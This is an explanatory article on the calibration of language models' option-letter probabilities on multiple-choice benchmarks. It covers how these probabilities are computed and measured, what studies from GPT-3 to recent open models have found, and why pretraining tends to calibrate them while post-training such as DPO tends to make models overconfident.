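# Why option-letter probabilities make language models look well calibrated on multiple-choice questions

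## How a model answers a lettered question and what calibration measures

In statistics and machine learning, calibration is how closely a predictor's probabilities match how often the predicted things turn out true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Researchers often use multiple-choice questions to test the calibration of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They show the model a question with lettered answers, look up the probability it gives to each letter, and check how often letters with a given probability are right. Large models often do well on this test. But the letter probabilities are a by-product of text prediction, so whether they show that a model knows how much it knows depends on how the model produces them.

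### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a single character. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. For any stretch of text, the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function known as the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With S for the text so far and z(t) for the logit of token t:

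P(t | S) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary

In Barolo's illustration, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign a probability of 8 percent to "participants" as the next token, 6 percent to "women", and the rest to thousands of other tokens. To produce a longer text, the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. A setting called temperature adjusts the distribution before each pick. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, higher ones make the probabilities more even, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

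The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The negative logarithm of that probability measures how surprising the token was. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than really answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model given one quiz question may well continue with another, because quiz questions tend to come in lists in its training text.

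A base model's probabilities estimate how text continues, and post-training shifts them toward outputs that people like or that earn rewards. Developers train the base model further on examples of instructions with good responses, then usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two main forms of reinforcement learning, one that bases rewards on human preferences and one that rewards answers verified as correct, for example to mathematics problems. The chatbots that most people use are post-trained models.

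### The lettered prompt

A complete multiple-choice prompt looks like this:

```
Question: Which is the largest moon in the solar system?
Choices:
(A) Ganymede
(B) Titan
(C) Callisto
(D) Europa
Answer:
```

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used this layout and identified each answer only by its label. The text stops after "Answer:", where the natural continuation is a choice. The model need not write anything, because the researcher looks up the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. These are the letter probabilities. Researchers often put a few solved questions in the same layout before the real one to show what form the answer should take. A test with five such examples is called "five-shot", and a test without any is called "zero-shot".

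Which entries to look up depends on small formatting details. If the labels have brackets, the answer begins with an opening bracket and the letter comes one token later. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, compared plain labels with bracketed ones and recorded the bracket's probability separately, as a measure of how likely the model was to start with a choice. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that a space also changes the token. In the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1, the letter D is token 35, and D with a space before it is token 423. Published evaluations differ on which of the two they read, and this difference alone shifted accuracy by as much as 11 percent.

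The method also assumes that the model answers immediately. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small post-trained models to reason step by step on a set of science questions, then scored only the first character of the output. Average accuracy was 0.14, compared with 0.80 for prompts that did not ask for reasoning. The models had mostly found the right answers, but their output began with words such as "The" or "Let". When the researchers searched the same outputs for the final answer, they recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

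*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) raises a more basic difficulty for base models. Good textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and the paper reports examples in an open pretraining corpus. A base model may therefore continue "Answer:" with a wrong letter and an explanation of why it is wrong, and still be predicting text perfectly well. On this view, we can't treat the letter as the model's attempt to answer correctly. This is a fair point about what the letter's probability means, but we can find out how closely that probability tracks the right answer only by counting how often the model is right.

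### Raw and normalized letter probability

The raw letter probability is the letter's share of all possible next tokens, P(A | S) for the letter A. Since the vocabulary holds many thousands of other tokens, the raw probabilities of the four letters add up to less than 1. The normalized letter probability is the letter's share of the valid letters only:

normalized(A) = P(A | S) / [P(A | S) + P(B | S) + P(C | S) + P(D | S)]

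Suppose a model gives the following probabilities for the question about moons at the position where the letter belongs. The probabilities of the four letters sum to 0.70, so we normalize them by dividing each by 0.70.

| Next token | Raw | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| A (Ganymede) | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| B (Titan) | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| C (Callisto) | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| D (Europa) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| All other tokens | 0.30 | left out |

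Some researchers instead apply the softmax to only the four letters' logits. This gives the same result, because the sum over the whole vocabulary is the denominator of every raw probability and cancels in the division.

Normalizing doesn't change which letter is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. It does change the confidence, which is the probability of that letter, for example from 0.42 to 0.60. With four options, normalized confidence cannot fall below 0.25, but raw confidence can be close to zero if the model puts most of its probability on tokens other than the option letters.

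The raw figure mixes two uncertainties that He and colleagues separate: whether the response will begin with a letter at all, and which candidate the model will choose. In the example, the model gives a probability of 0.70 to answering with some letter and, if it does, 0.60 to A, so the raw figure is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. Normalizing removes the first uncertainty, leaving 0.60. Karmakar and Chatterjee note that both figures appear in the literature under the same names, although the choice between them changed the measured calibration error by 0.149 on average in their tests. To compute either figure, a researcher needs the model's probabilities, and companies that offer their models only through an online interface do not usually release all of them. For this reason, *Mind the Gap* covers only models with downloadable parameters.

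### Calibration and the reliability diagram

The standard definition comes from work on image and text classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1,

P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration describes a model's answers to a collection of questions, since a single answer is only right or wrong. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) stress that calibration depends heavily on the collection. The same model can be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on law.

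Answers rarely have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group those with similar confidence into bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If the model is calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the model was overconfident, and points above it mean the model was right more often than its probabilities implied.

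Meteorologists made such comparisons long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts into five classes and listed how often it rained in each. It rained on at most half of the occasions in every class, even the one for forecasts of 80 to 100 percent. Brier concluded that the forecasts carried information but that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

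### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin one takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, ignores its sign, and weights it by the bin's share of all answers:

ECE = Σ (n(m) / N) × |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|, where the sum runs over the bins m

Here n(m) is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gave 100 answers a confidence of 0.60, and 55 were right, and gave another 100 a confidence of 0.90, and 85 were right. Each bin has a gap of 0.05 and a weight of one half, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05. Because the ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. If 65 answers in the lower bin had been right, the model would have been underconfident there and overconfident in the upper bin. Average confidence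 and average accuracy would both have been 0.75, but the ECE would still have been 0.05. Opposite errors within a single bin do cancel, so the ECE doesn't reflect them.

An ECE also depends on how the evaluator computes it. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. The latter also plot every option in their calibration charts but compute the ECE from the top choice alone, which they note gives a larger error than using all options would. This is to be expected, because a multiple-choice test produces many wrong options with probabilities near zero, where there is little room for a gap between confidence and accuracy. The ECE can also change depending on whether the evaluator includes the space before the letter. On MMLU, a widely used test with questions from 57 subjects, *Mind the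 Gap* reports an ECE of 2.58 percent for the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 when the evaluator reads the bare letter, and 0.50 percent when the evaluator reads the letter with its space.

### AUROC and the Brier score

Besides being calibrated, a good confidence score should discriminate, meaning that it separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

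The 200 answers above include 140 right and 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 possible pairs. In 85 × 45 = 3,825 of them, the right answer has confidence 0.90 and the wrong one 0.60. Another 3,750 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (3,825 + 1,875) / 8,400, or about 0.68. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence would leave it at 0.68 but raise the ECE from 0.05 to 0.325. Confidences can also have a low ECE without being informative.

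The Brier score reflects both qualities. In the form that Kadavath and colleagues use, it is the average of (p − c)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right and c is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, and the 200 answers score 0.19. Brier's original version adds up the squared differences over all possible outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Ganymede is the right answer, so the normalized probabilities in the table score 0.16 on the one-answer version and about 0.26 on the original.

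Brier wanted a score that no forecaster could improve by saying something other than what he believed, and a line of algebra shows why this one qualifies. If an answer is right with true chance q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Overstating or understating certainty therefore makes the expected score worse.

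### Where the confidence comes from

All these measures take a confidence as given, and nothing in them requires that it come from a letter. When a model answers in its own words, the researcher has to get the number some other way. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, to borrow an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, and each wording has a probability of its own. Studies of calibration draw on four sources:

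- Letter probability: the probability of the preferred option letter as the next token, raw or normalized.
- Answer-string probability: the probability of one exact wording of an open answer, which one gets by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
- Sampling: the model answers the same question many times, and the share of answers that agree in meaning with the most common one is its semantic confidence.
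- Asking the model: it either writes out a probability, its stated confidence, or judges a proposed answer, in which case the probability it gives to "True" is P(True).

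## The finding that large pretrained models give calibrated letter probabilities

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark. It was the first large test of letter probabilities, and the paper concluded that OpenAI's GPT-3 was uncalibrated. Within two years, DeepMind and Anthropic had both reported good calibration for their own models, and later papers treat this as normal for large base models. The studies tested different models and plotted the probabilities differently, and a model can look calibrated more easily on some of the charts than on others.

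### GPT-3 and Gopher

Hendrycks and colleagues collected 15,908 questions from freely available sources such as practice exams, and gave the test questions to four versions of GPT-3 with between 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each prompt opened with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" and the name of the subject. Five-shot prompts also included five solved questions from the same subject. The researchers took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. The three smaller models scored about 25 percent, no better than guessing. The largest scored 37.7 percent zero-shot and 43.9 percent five-shot.

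To check calibration, the researchers compared GPT-3's average confidence in each subject with its accuracy in that subject. Zero-shot, the gap reached 24 percentage points in some subjects, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects was 0.63. With solved examples in the prompt, the largest gap fell to 14 points and the correlation rose to 0.81. They also computed a root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. It was 19.4 percent for zero-shot elementary mathematics.

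Some of the gap that remained with solved examples may be due to chance. The smallest subjects have only 100 test questions, so at an accuracy near 44 percent, their scores have a standard error of about five points. Even a perfectly calibrated model could easily be ten points off in one or two of the 57 subjects. The zero-shot gap of 24 points is too large to explain this way.

The paper also describes some of GPT-3's confident mistakes, such as answering with 97.5 percent confidence that human somatic cells contain 23 chromosomes, which is the number of pairs. A single mistake like this doesn't count against calibration, because a calibrated model would get about one in forty answers wrong at that confidence, and the subject averages are much better evidence of how well calibrated the model is.

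The next year, DeepMind tested Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on the same benchmark. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), its report on the model, covers calibration in one sentence and one chart, and describes Gopher's predictions as calibrated. The prompt differed slightly from GPT-3's. It introduced the questions as ones that a "highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI" was answering, and the researchers scored the whole label, including the brackets, rather than just the letter. Gopher was also far more accurate than GPT-3, with a five-shot accuracy of 60.0 percent.

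Each point in DeepMind's chart stands for one subject, as in the GPT-3 study, and averaging over a subject can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on half the questions in a subject and 0.3 on the other half, and gets 60 percent of each half right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.6, so the subject lies on the diagonal, even though the model is overconfident by 30 points on one half and underconfident by 30 points on the other. A large gap between average confidence and accuracy therefore shows that a model is miscalibrated, but a miscalibrated model can also have a small gap. This makes GPT-3's poor zero-shot result stronger evidence of miscalibration than Gopher's good result is of calibration.

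### Anthropic's 2022 study

Gopher's result led Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic to try a variety of multiple-choice formats. They wanted to know whether a base model's unadjusted probabilities would match its accuracy if the question had the right layout. Earlier work on question answering had typically found that a language model's probabilities needed adjusting first.

They tested four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens. They left out smaller models because those did badly on many of the tests. The questions came from every multiple-choice task in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models, and from four other benchmarks:

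- MMLU.
- TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions.
- LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning.
- QuALITY, which asks about long passages of text.

With lettered options, the largest models tended to be well calibrated on all of these tests. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, as earlier BIG-bench results had shown across a wide range of models. It was usually good even zero-shot and improved with five solved examples. The 52-billion-parameter model did well even on LogiQA, which is hard for language models. Larger models had been known to do worse on TruthfulQA, but the researchers didn't see that pattern when the model could read the options before choosing.

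It isn't clear what the solved examples contribute. Kadavath and colleagues drew them at random from the test. For BIG-bench, where they compared zero-shot with five-shot prompts, all five came from the same task as the question. The examples therefore showed the model both how to format an answer and what the task's questions and correct answers look like, and either could have improved calibration.

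Within Anthropic's series, larger models were better calibrated, but GPT-3, which has more than three times as many parameters as the largest of them, was poorly calibrated. The two studies used different training data, prompts and measures, and neither ran both families of models through the same test, so we can't say which difference mattered. Size may matter less for open answers. When Nakkiran and colleagues grouped these by meaning, even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

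### What pooling the options does to a curve

Most of Anthropic's evidence consists of calibration curves, whose shape depends on which predictions they include. The curves pool every option for every question into ten bins of equal size, while the expected calibration error (ECE) covers only the model's preferred option for each question.

In a made-up example with 1,000 four-option questions, a model always gives a probability of 0.85 to its preferred option and 0.05 to each of the others. The preferred option is right 70 percent of the time, and each of the others is right 10 percent of the time.

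| Options | Number | Average probability | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Others | 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| All | 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last row is zero whatever the model's quality, because normalized probabilities add up to 1 on every question and exactly one option is right. With four options, both averages are therefore always 0.25. This means a pooled curve can't lie entirely above or below the diagonal. An overconfident model's curve is typically too low on the right and too high on the left.

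Pooling also makes calibration errors look smaller, because three of every four plotted options are wrong and most of those have low probabilities. In the example, the preferred options fill only two and a half of the ten bins. Seven of the ten points lie at a probability of 0.05 and an accuracy of 0.10. They are so close to the diagonal that the model looks nearly calibrated there, even though these options are right twice as often as their probabilities imply. The average gap over all 4,000 options is 0.075, half the 0.15 gap for the preferred options alone.

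Pooling is still useful because it tests the whole distribution, including whether options with a probability of 0.1 are right one time in ten, which a chart of preferred options can't test. But for judging how far to trust the model's answer, the right-hand end of the curve matters most, and only a few of the ten points may lie there.

### Accuracy and calibration across tasks

A model that is nearly always right and nearly always certain has a low ECE, so good calibration might simply reflect easy questions. Kadavath and colleagues checked this by plotting the ECE for each BIG-bench task against accuracy. Because tasks have different numbers of options, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

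normalized accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a four-option task, for example, an accuracy of 62.5 percent becomes 0.5. Larger models were more accurate and better calibrated, but the researchers found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across tasks.

This is decent evidence that easy questions don't explain the result, though small tasks make it less precise. With ten bins, a task of 100 questions leaves ten answers per bin. If a perfectly calibrated model were right about half the time in every bin, chance alone would give it an ECE of about 0.12, or about 0.04 with 1,000 questions. Noise on this scale could hide a weak relationship between accuracy and calibration, but probably not a strong one.

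### GPT-4

The best-known chart of calibrated letter probabilities appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It compares GPT-4 before and after post-training on the same subset of MMLU. OpenAI describes the base model as "highly calibrated", and the chart shows much worse calibration after post-training. Accuracy hardly differed on the report's multiple-choice exams, where the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the post-trained model 74.0 percent.

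OpenAI's bins contain the probabilities of all four letters for every question, so the chart has the same weakness as Anthropic's pooled curves. The weakness is probably greater here, because the base model got 86.4 percent of MMLU right, and a model that accurate usually gives most of the wrong letters very little probability. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable than either curve alone, since both charts use the same questions and pool the probabilities the same way.

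The report doesn't identify the MMLU subset or explain how OpenAI chose it. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, architecture and training data. The GPT-4 result extends the finding to a much more accurate model, but outside researchers can't check how much that result depends on the choice of questions.

Later papers still rely on this chart. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints it and notes that the only plausible responses in the test are the four letters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cite OpenAI's report when they contrast calibrated base models with less calibrated post-trained ones. The general claim that base models are calibrated is therefore much more common than new measurements of their calibration.

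### Base models released since 2025

Researchers have published few measurements of letter probabilities for base models released in 2025 or 2026. The broadest comes from Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, who set out to repeat and extend OpenAI's test on models with downloadable parameters. Their base models include three from 2025: Mistral Small 3.1, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also tested two from 2024, Mistral Nemo and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The questions came from four sources:

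- MMLU.
- ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.
- A multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems.
- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The researchers first had to get the base models to answer with a letter. They wrote four prompts, each with three solved examples, and measured the total probability the four letters received. The prompt they chose put instructions to reply with only a letter before the examples. It worked best on average across base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, but the base models gave the letters only 24 percent of their probability. With a plainer prompt that had no instructions, they gave the letters 59 percent.

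This makes normalization essential. If the letters together get 24 percent of the probability, average raw confidence can't exceed 0.24, even for a model that is right nearly every time. Müller and colleagues expected that raw probabilities might reflect a model's general uncertainty, but found that they mostly reflected how well the model had picked up the format. Normalizing significantly improved the calibration of the Mistral Small 3.1 base model.

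The researchers left one 2025 base model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, out of the calibration test because they could not measure its letter probabilities. Their software returned only the 20 most probable next tokens, and none of the four letters appeared among them on any of the 25,316 questions, whichever prompt was used. The results therefore describe base models that continued the text as a quiz, with an answer letter. It is unknown whether Gemma would have been calibrated with a more suitable prompt.

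Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, raised the ECE in most of the model families they could test. They also found much higher errors on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU. The main charts in their appendix include only the model's preferred letter, so they are a stricter test than the pooled curves from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The higher errors on reasoning questions seem to conflict with Anthropic's good result on LogiQA and with the lack of correlation across BIG-bench. But Müller and colleagues describe a pattern across base and post-trained models together, on only four sets of questions, so it may be weaker for base models alone. Difficulty may also be the wrong thing to compare, because a word problem takes several steps and a base model in this test has to choose its letter without writing any of them down. It could be calibrated on hard factual questions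 and still be poorly calibrated on calculations it could not write out.

Other recent figures are for older models. *Mind the Gap*, for example, reports low errors on MMLU for a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024.

### The scope of the finding

These studies support a claim of calibration only for large base models answering benchmark questions with lettered options, when the prompt makes clear that a letter comes next. Under those conditions, a model's normalized letter probabilities roughly match how often each letter is right. The evidence is strongest for questions of fact and for prompts with a few solved examples. Kadavath and colleagues warned that models with further training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, would not be so well calibrated.

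The restriction to benchmark questions matters because a model may have seen some of them during pretraining. Models tend to answer memorized questions confidently and correctly, so these questions can improve a calibration chart even if the model is no better calibrated on new ones. OpenAI found that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data, so it left that benchmark out of its reported results.

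Hendrycks and colleagues looked for memorization in GPT-3 by checking whether it was more accurate in subjects whose questions were easier for it to predict as text, as memorized questions should be. Accuracy tended to be lower in those subjects, with a correlation of −0.43 zero-shot and −0.56 with solved examples, and they concluded that GPT-3 had not memorized the exact questions. But they ran that check before MMLU had circulated online, so it doesn't show whether later models learned the questions from the web.

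## Why text prediction calibrates the letters and later training often undoes it

Developers train base models to predict text, and calibrated letter probabilities are a side effect of how they score the predictions. The score is the log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Confident mistakes raise this loss a great deal. With natural logarithms, a token's loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, 2.30 at 0.1 and 4.61 at 0.01.

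### The cost of a gap between confidence and accuracy

Suppose the training text contains many four-option questions followed by the right letter. On some of them, the model gives a probability of 0.70 to its preferred letter and 0.10 to each of the others, but the preferred letter is right only 60 percent of the time. The loss is 0.357 when the preferred letter is right and 2.303 when it is wrong, so the average loss is 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 1.135. The table shows how this average changes if the model gives its preferred letter a different probability on the same questions.

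| Preferred letter | Each other letter | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.033 | 1.424 |
| 0.80 | 0.067 | 1.217 |
| 0.70 | 0.100 | 1.135 |
| 0.60 | 0.133 | 1.112 |
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 1.133 |

The loss is lowest when the probability equals the accuracy. Going from 0.70 to 0.60 raises the loss on the questions the model gets right, from 0.357 to 0.511, but lowers it on the others from 2.303 to 2.015, and the saving is larger overall. The same holds for any accuracy q. If the preferred letter has probability p and the others share the rest equally, the average loss is

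L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln((1 − p) / 3)

and its slope is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is positive when p is above q and negative when p is below it, so the minimum is at p = q. The Brier score has the same property, and statisticians call such scores proper.

Training reduces the gap by adjusting the logits. The log loss pushes the preferred letter's logit up by an amount proportional to 1 − p when that letter is right, and down by an amount proportional to p when it is wrong. Over 100 of the questions above, the relative sizes of the total upward and downward pushes are 60 × 0.30 = 18 and 40 × 0.70 = 28. The net push is therefore downward until p falls to 0.60, where the two balance.

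Here "right" means only that the letter matches the one printed in the text. If the answer keys in the training text contained mistakes, log loss would calibrate the model to the keys rather than to the correct answers. The reduction in loss is also small, about 0.023 per question, and answer letters make up a tiny part of a pretraining corpus. The calculation shows that better probabilities exist, but training may not find them.

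### What is proved and what is conjectured

Nakkiran and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem that also covers answers of more than one token. They sort a model's possible outputs into classes, for example by putting every wording of "Paris" into one class. The model's confidence c is the total probability of its most probable class. They then consider a family of simple adjustments, each of which changes the probability of every output z in that class by a factor that depends only on c:

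new P(z) ∝ P(z) × exp(τ(c)) if z is in the most probable class, and ∝ P(z) otherwise

Here τ can be any function with values between −1 and 1, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, the adjustment needed at c = 0.70 is τ = −0.442, which multiplies the preferred letter's probability by 0.643, reducing it from 0.70 to 0.45. The other letters still total 0.30, so rescaling gives the preferred letter 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60.

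According to the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its average log loss on them. A very small adjustment changes the loss at confidence c by τ(c) × (c − accuracy at c). If there is a gap between confidence and accuracy at some level, a τ with the opposite sign to the gap reduces the loss. If there is no gap at any level, the slope is zero for every τ, and because log loss is convex in the size of the adjustment, the loss is already at its minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when such adjustments can lower its loss only slightly.

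The theorem applies to any model, however developers trained it. To conclude that pretraining produces calibration, we must also assume that pretraining leaves no easy improvements unused, which is a conjecture. In support, Nakkiran and colleagues cite an earlier result, which shows that if small neural networks can represent a set of adjustments, the best network of a slightly larger size has little to gain from them. But training may not find that best network. The assumption must also hold separately for each set of test questions, which is plausible only if the pretraining text contains a reasonable amount of similar material.

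The claim that the adjustments are easy to learn is also a conjecture. A model writes one token at a time, so to make all "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token according to where the answer is likely to end up. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the model could do this if it had access to the model's current probability of ending in the most probable class. The proof shows that the extended model could represent the adjustment, but their evidence on whether training would learn it comes from experiments, mostly with open answers.

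*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses a simpler measure of miscalibration. It takes all texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability and compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training distribution. If the totals differ, multiplying the model's probabilities for these texts by a common factor would lower the log loss, so pretraining should make the difference small. The reasoning is the same as the theorem's, but it applies to a single threshold rather than to every level of confidence.

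### Why one-letter answers are the easiest case

When the answer is a single letter, each class contains one token, and the model's distribution over answers is its next-token distribution. Its confidence is already among the probabilities it computes, so it doesn't have to predict how a sentence will end. The adjustment in the example only requires lowering one logit by 0.442. This makes the conjecture about learnability nearly trivial, but the argument still depends on the assumption that pretraining makes all the easy improvements.

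The argument also extends to groups of questions that the model can distinguish. If a model were overconfident on law and underconfident on trivia, it could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on law and raising it on trivia, and a question's wording usually makes its subject obvious. This works only for kinds of questions common enough in the training text. Few web pages follow an arithmetic word problem with just a letter and no working, which may be one reason Müller and colleagues measured larger errors on such problems.

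Log loss calibrates the prediction of text, so a raw letter probability can be a good prediction but a poor estimate of whether the letter is right. If many documents continue "Answer:" with something other than a letter, the model should give all four letters low probabilities. He et al. observed this in base models from Meta's Llama family. On MMLU with plain letters and no solved examples, the models were underconfident because the letters together received little probability. Five solved examples raised that total, and the calibration error fell sharply. With bracketed letters, much of the uncertainty about format applied to the opening bracket instead of the letter, and adding the solved examples made much less difference. This suggests that the choice among the letters was fairly well calibrated even without examples.

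### Why rewards favor certainty

Many post-training methods don't use log loss. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect calibration from these methods but doesn't rule it out, so overconfident chatbots are only weak evidence for the theory. A short calculation gives a more direct reason to expect overconfidence.

Later training might have the model sample answers to the same questions and give it one point for each correct answer. The preferred letter is right 60 percent of the time, so a model that gives it a probability of 0.60 earns 0.41 points per question on average. With a probability of 0.70 it earns 0.46, and with complete certainty 0.60. The average reward rises linearly with the probability on the preferred letter, so it keeps rising past the point where confidence matches accuracy and is highest at complete certainty. In practice, developers often limit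 how far the model can move from its starting point, but this doesn't change which answer probabilities earn the most reward.

Training on people's comparisons of responses can have a similar effect. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the one people preferred relative to the one they rejected. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe a known side effect called preference collapse. If 70 percent of people prefer one response, the trained model may give it nearly all of the probability that the two responses share. Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

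The chart in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* fits this explanation. Post-training hurt calibration but hardly changed accuracy, as one would expect if it made the model more confident without changing much of what it had learned. But OpenAI compared the model only before and after post-training, so the chart can't show which part of post-training was responsible.

### Which stage of post-training does the damage

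He and colleagues tested this with controlled experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on the simple task of picking the option that matched a given English word. Some versions learned only the format, such as writing "(A)" rather than "It's (A)", some learned only which letter to choose, and some learned both. They trained each kind with either DPO or supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example responses with ordinary log loss.

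On MMLU, the models that had learned only the format kept roughly the same accuracy, confidence and calibration as the base model given solved examples. All the models that had learned to choose letters became overconfident, especially the one trained with DPO on choices alone. This is the best evidence that models lose calibration because training alters how they choose between answers, and that they can learn to follow a format without losing it.

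Supervised fine-tuning also caused overconfidence, even though it uses log loss, because log loss calibrates a model only on the kind of data it is trained on. Once a model has learned to match words, near-certainty is justified on that task. But the fine-tuning data contain no MMLU questions, so the loss never penalizes the model for being just as certain about chemistry or law. Predicting calibration therefore requires knowing the training data as well as the objective.

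Results from complete post-training pipelines are similarly mixed. He and colleagues followed two of them on MMLU:

- In AlpacaFarm, which started from Llama, confidence rose throughout, during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- In Zephyr, which started from Mistral 7B, confidence stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply with DPO.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured three stages of a pipeline built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using medical exam questions from MedMCQA. The ECE was 14.9 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1 percent after DPO, and 25.2 percent after a last stage of reinforcement learning with verified answers. The paper doesn't list the base version of this model, but the slightly older Llama 3 base model of the same size had an ECE of 9.5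 percent on these questions.

Supervised fine-tuning didn't harm calibration in one pipeline and probably did in others, while DPO clearly made it worse both times. The last stage in Luo and colleagues' pipeline had almost no effect, even though the calculation above suggests that rewarding right answers should increase confidence. Perhaps the stage was too short, or its tasks were too unlike a medical quiz, to change the letter probabilities.

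### Overconfident but still informative

The widest survey of chat models, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024), tested 15 post-trained models, including GPT-4o, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers let each model write its answer, found the letter in the output and recorded the probability the model had given that letter. Most models were clearly overconfident, with probabilities above 0.95 even for groups of answers that were right only 60 percent of the time. Normalizing these raw probabilities would have made them higher still.

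More accurate models were no better calibrated. Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. More accurate models were better, however, at discriminating between right and wrong answers. Post-training had preserved information about which answers were likely to be right, but the probabilities no longer matched how often those answers were right.

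Plaut and colleagues showed that this information is still usable. They let models abstain, and scored one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of c points for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c), which is one half for a penalty of one point and two thirds for a penalty of two. If the models' probabilities were calibrated, these values would work directly as thresholds for answering. The chat models needed a different threshold, but 20 questions with known answers were enough to find one that improved scores substantially.

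The survey doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence came from post-training, because it has no base models for comparison. Plaut and colleagues wanted to use some, but couldn't get many of them to answer consistently in the right format.

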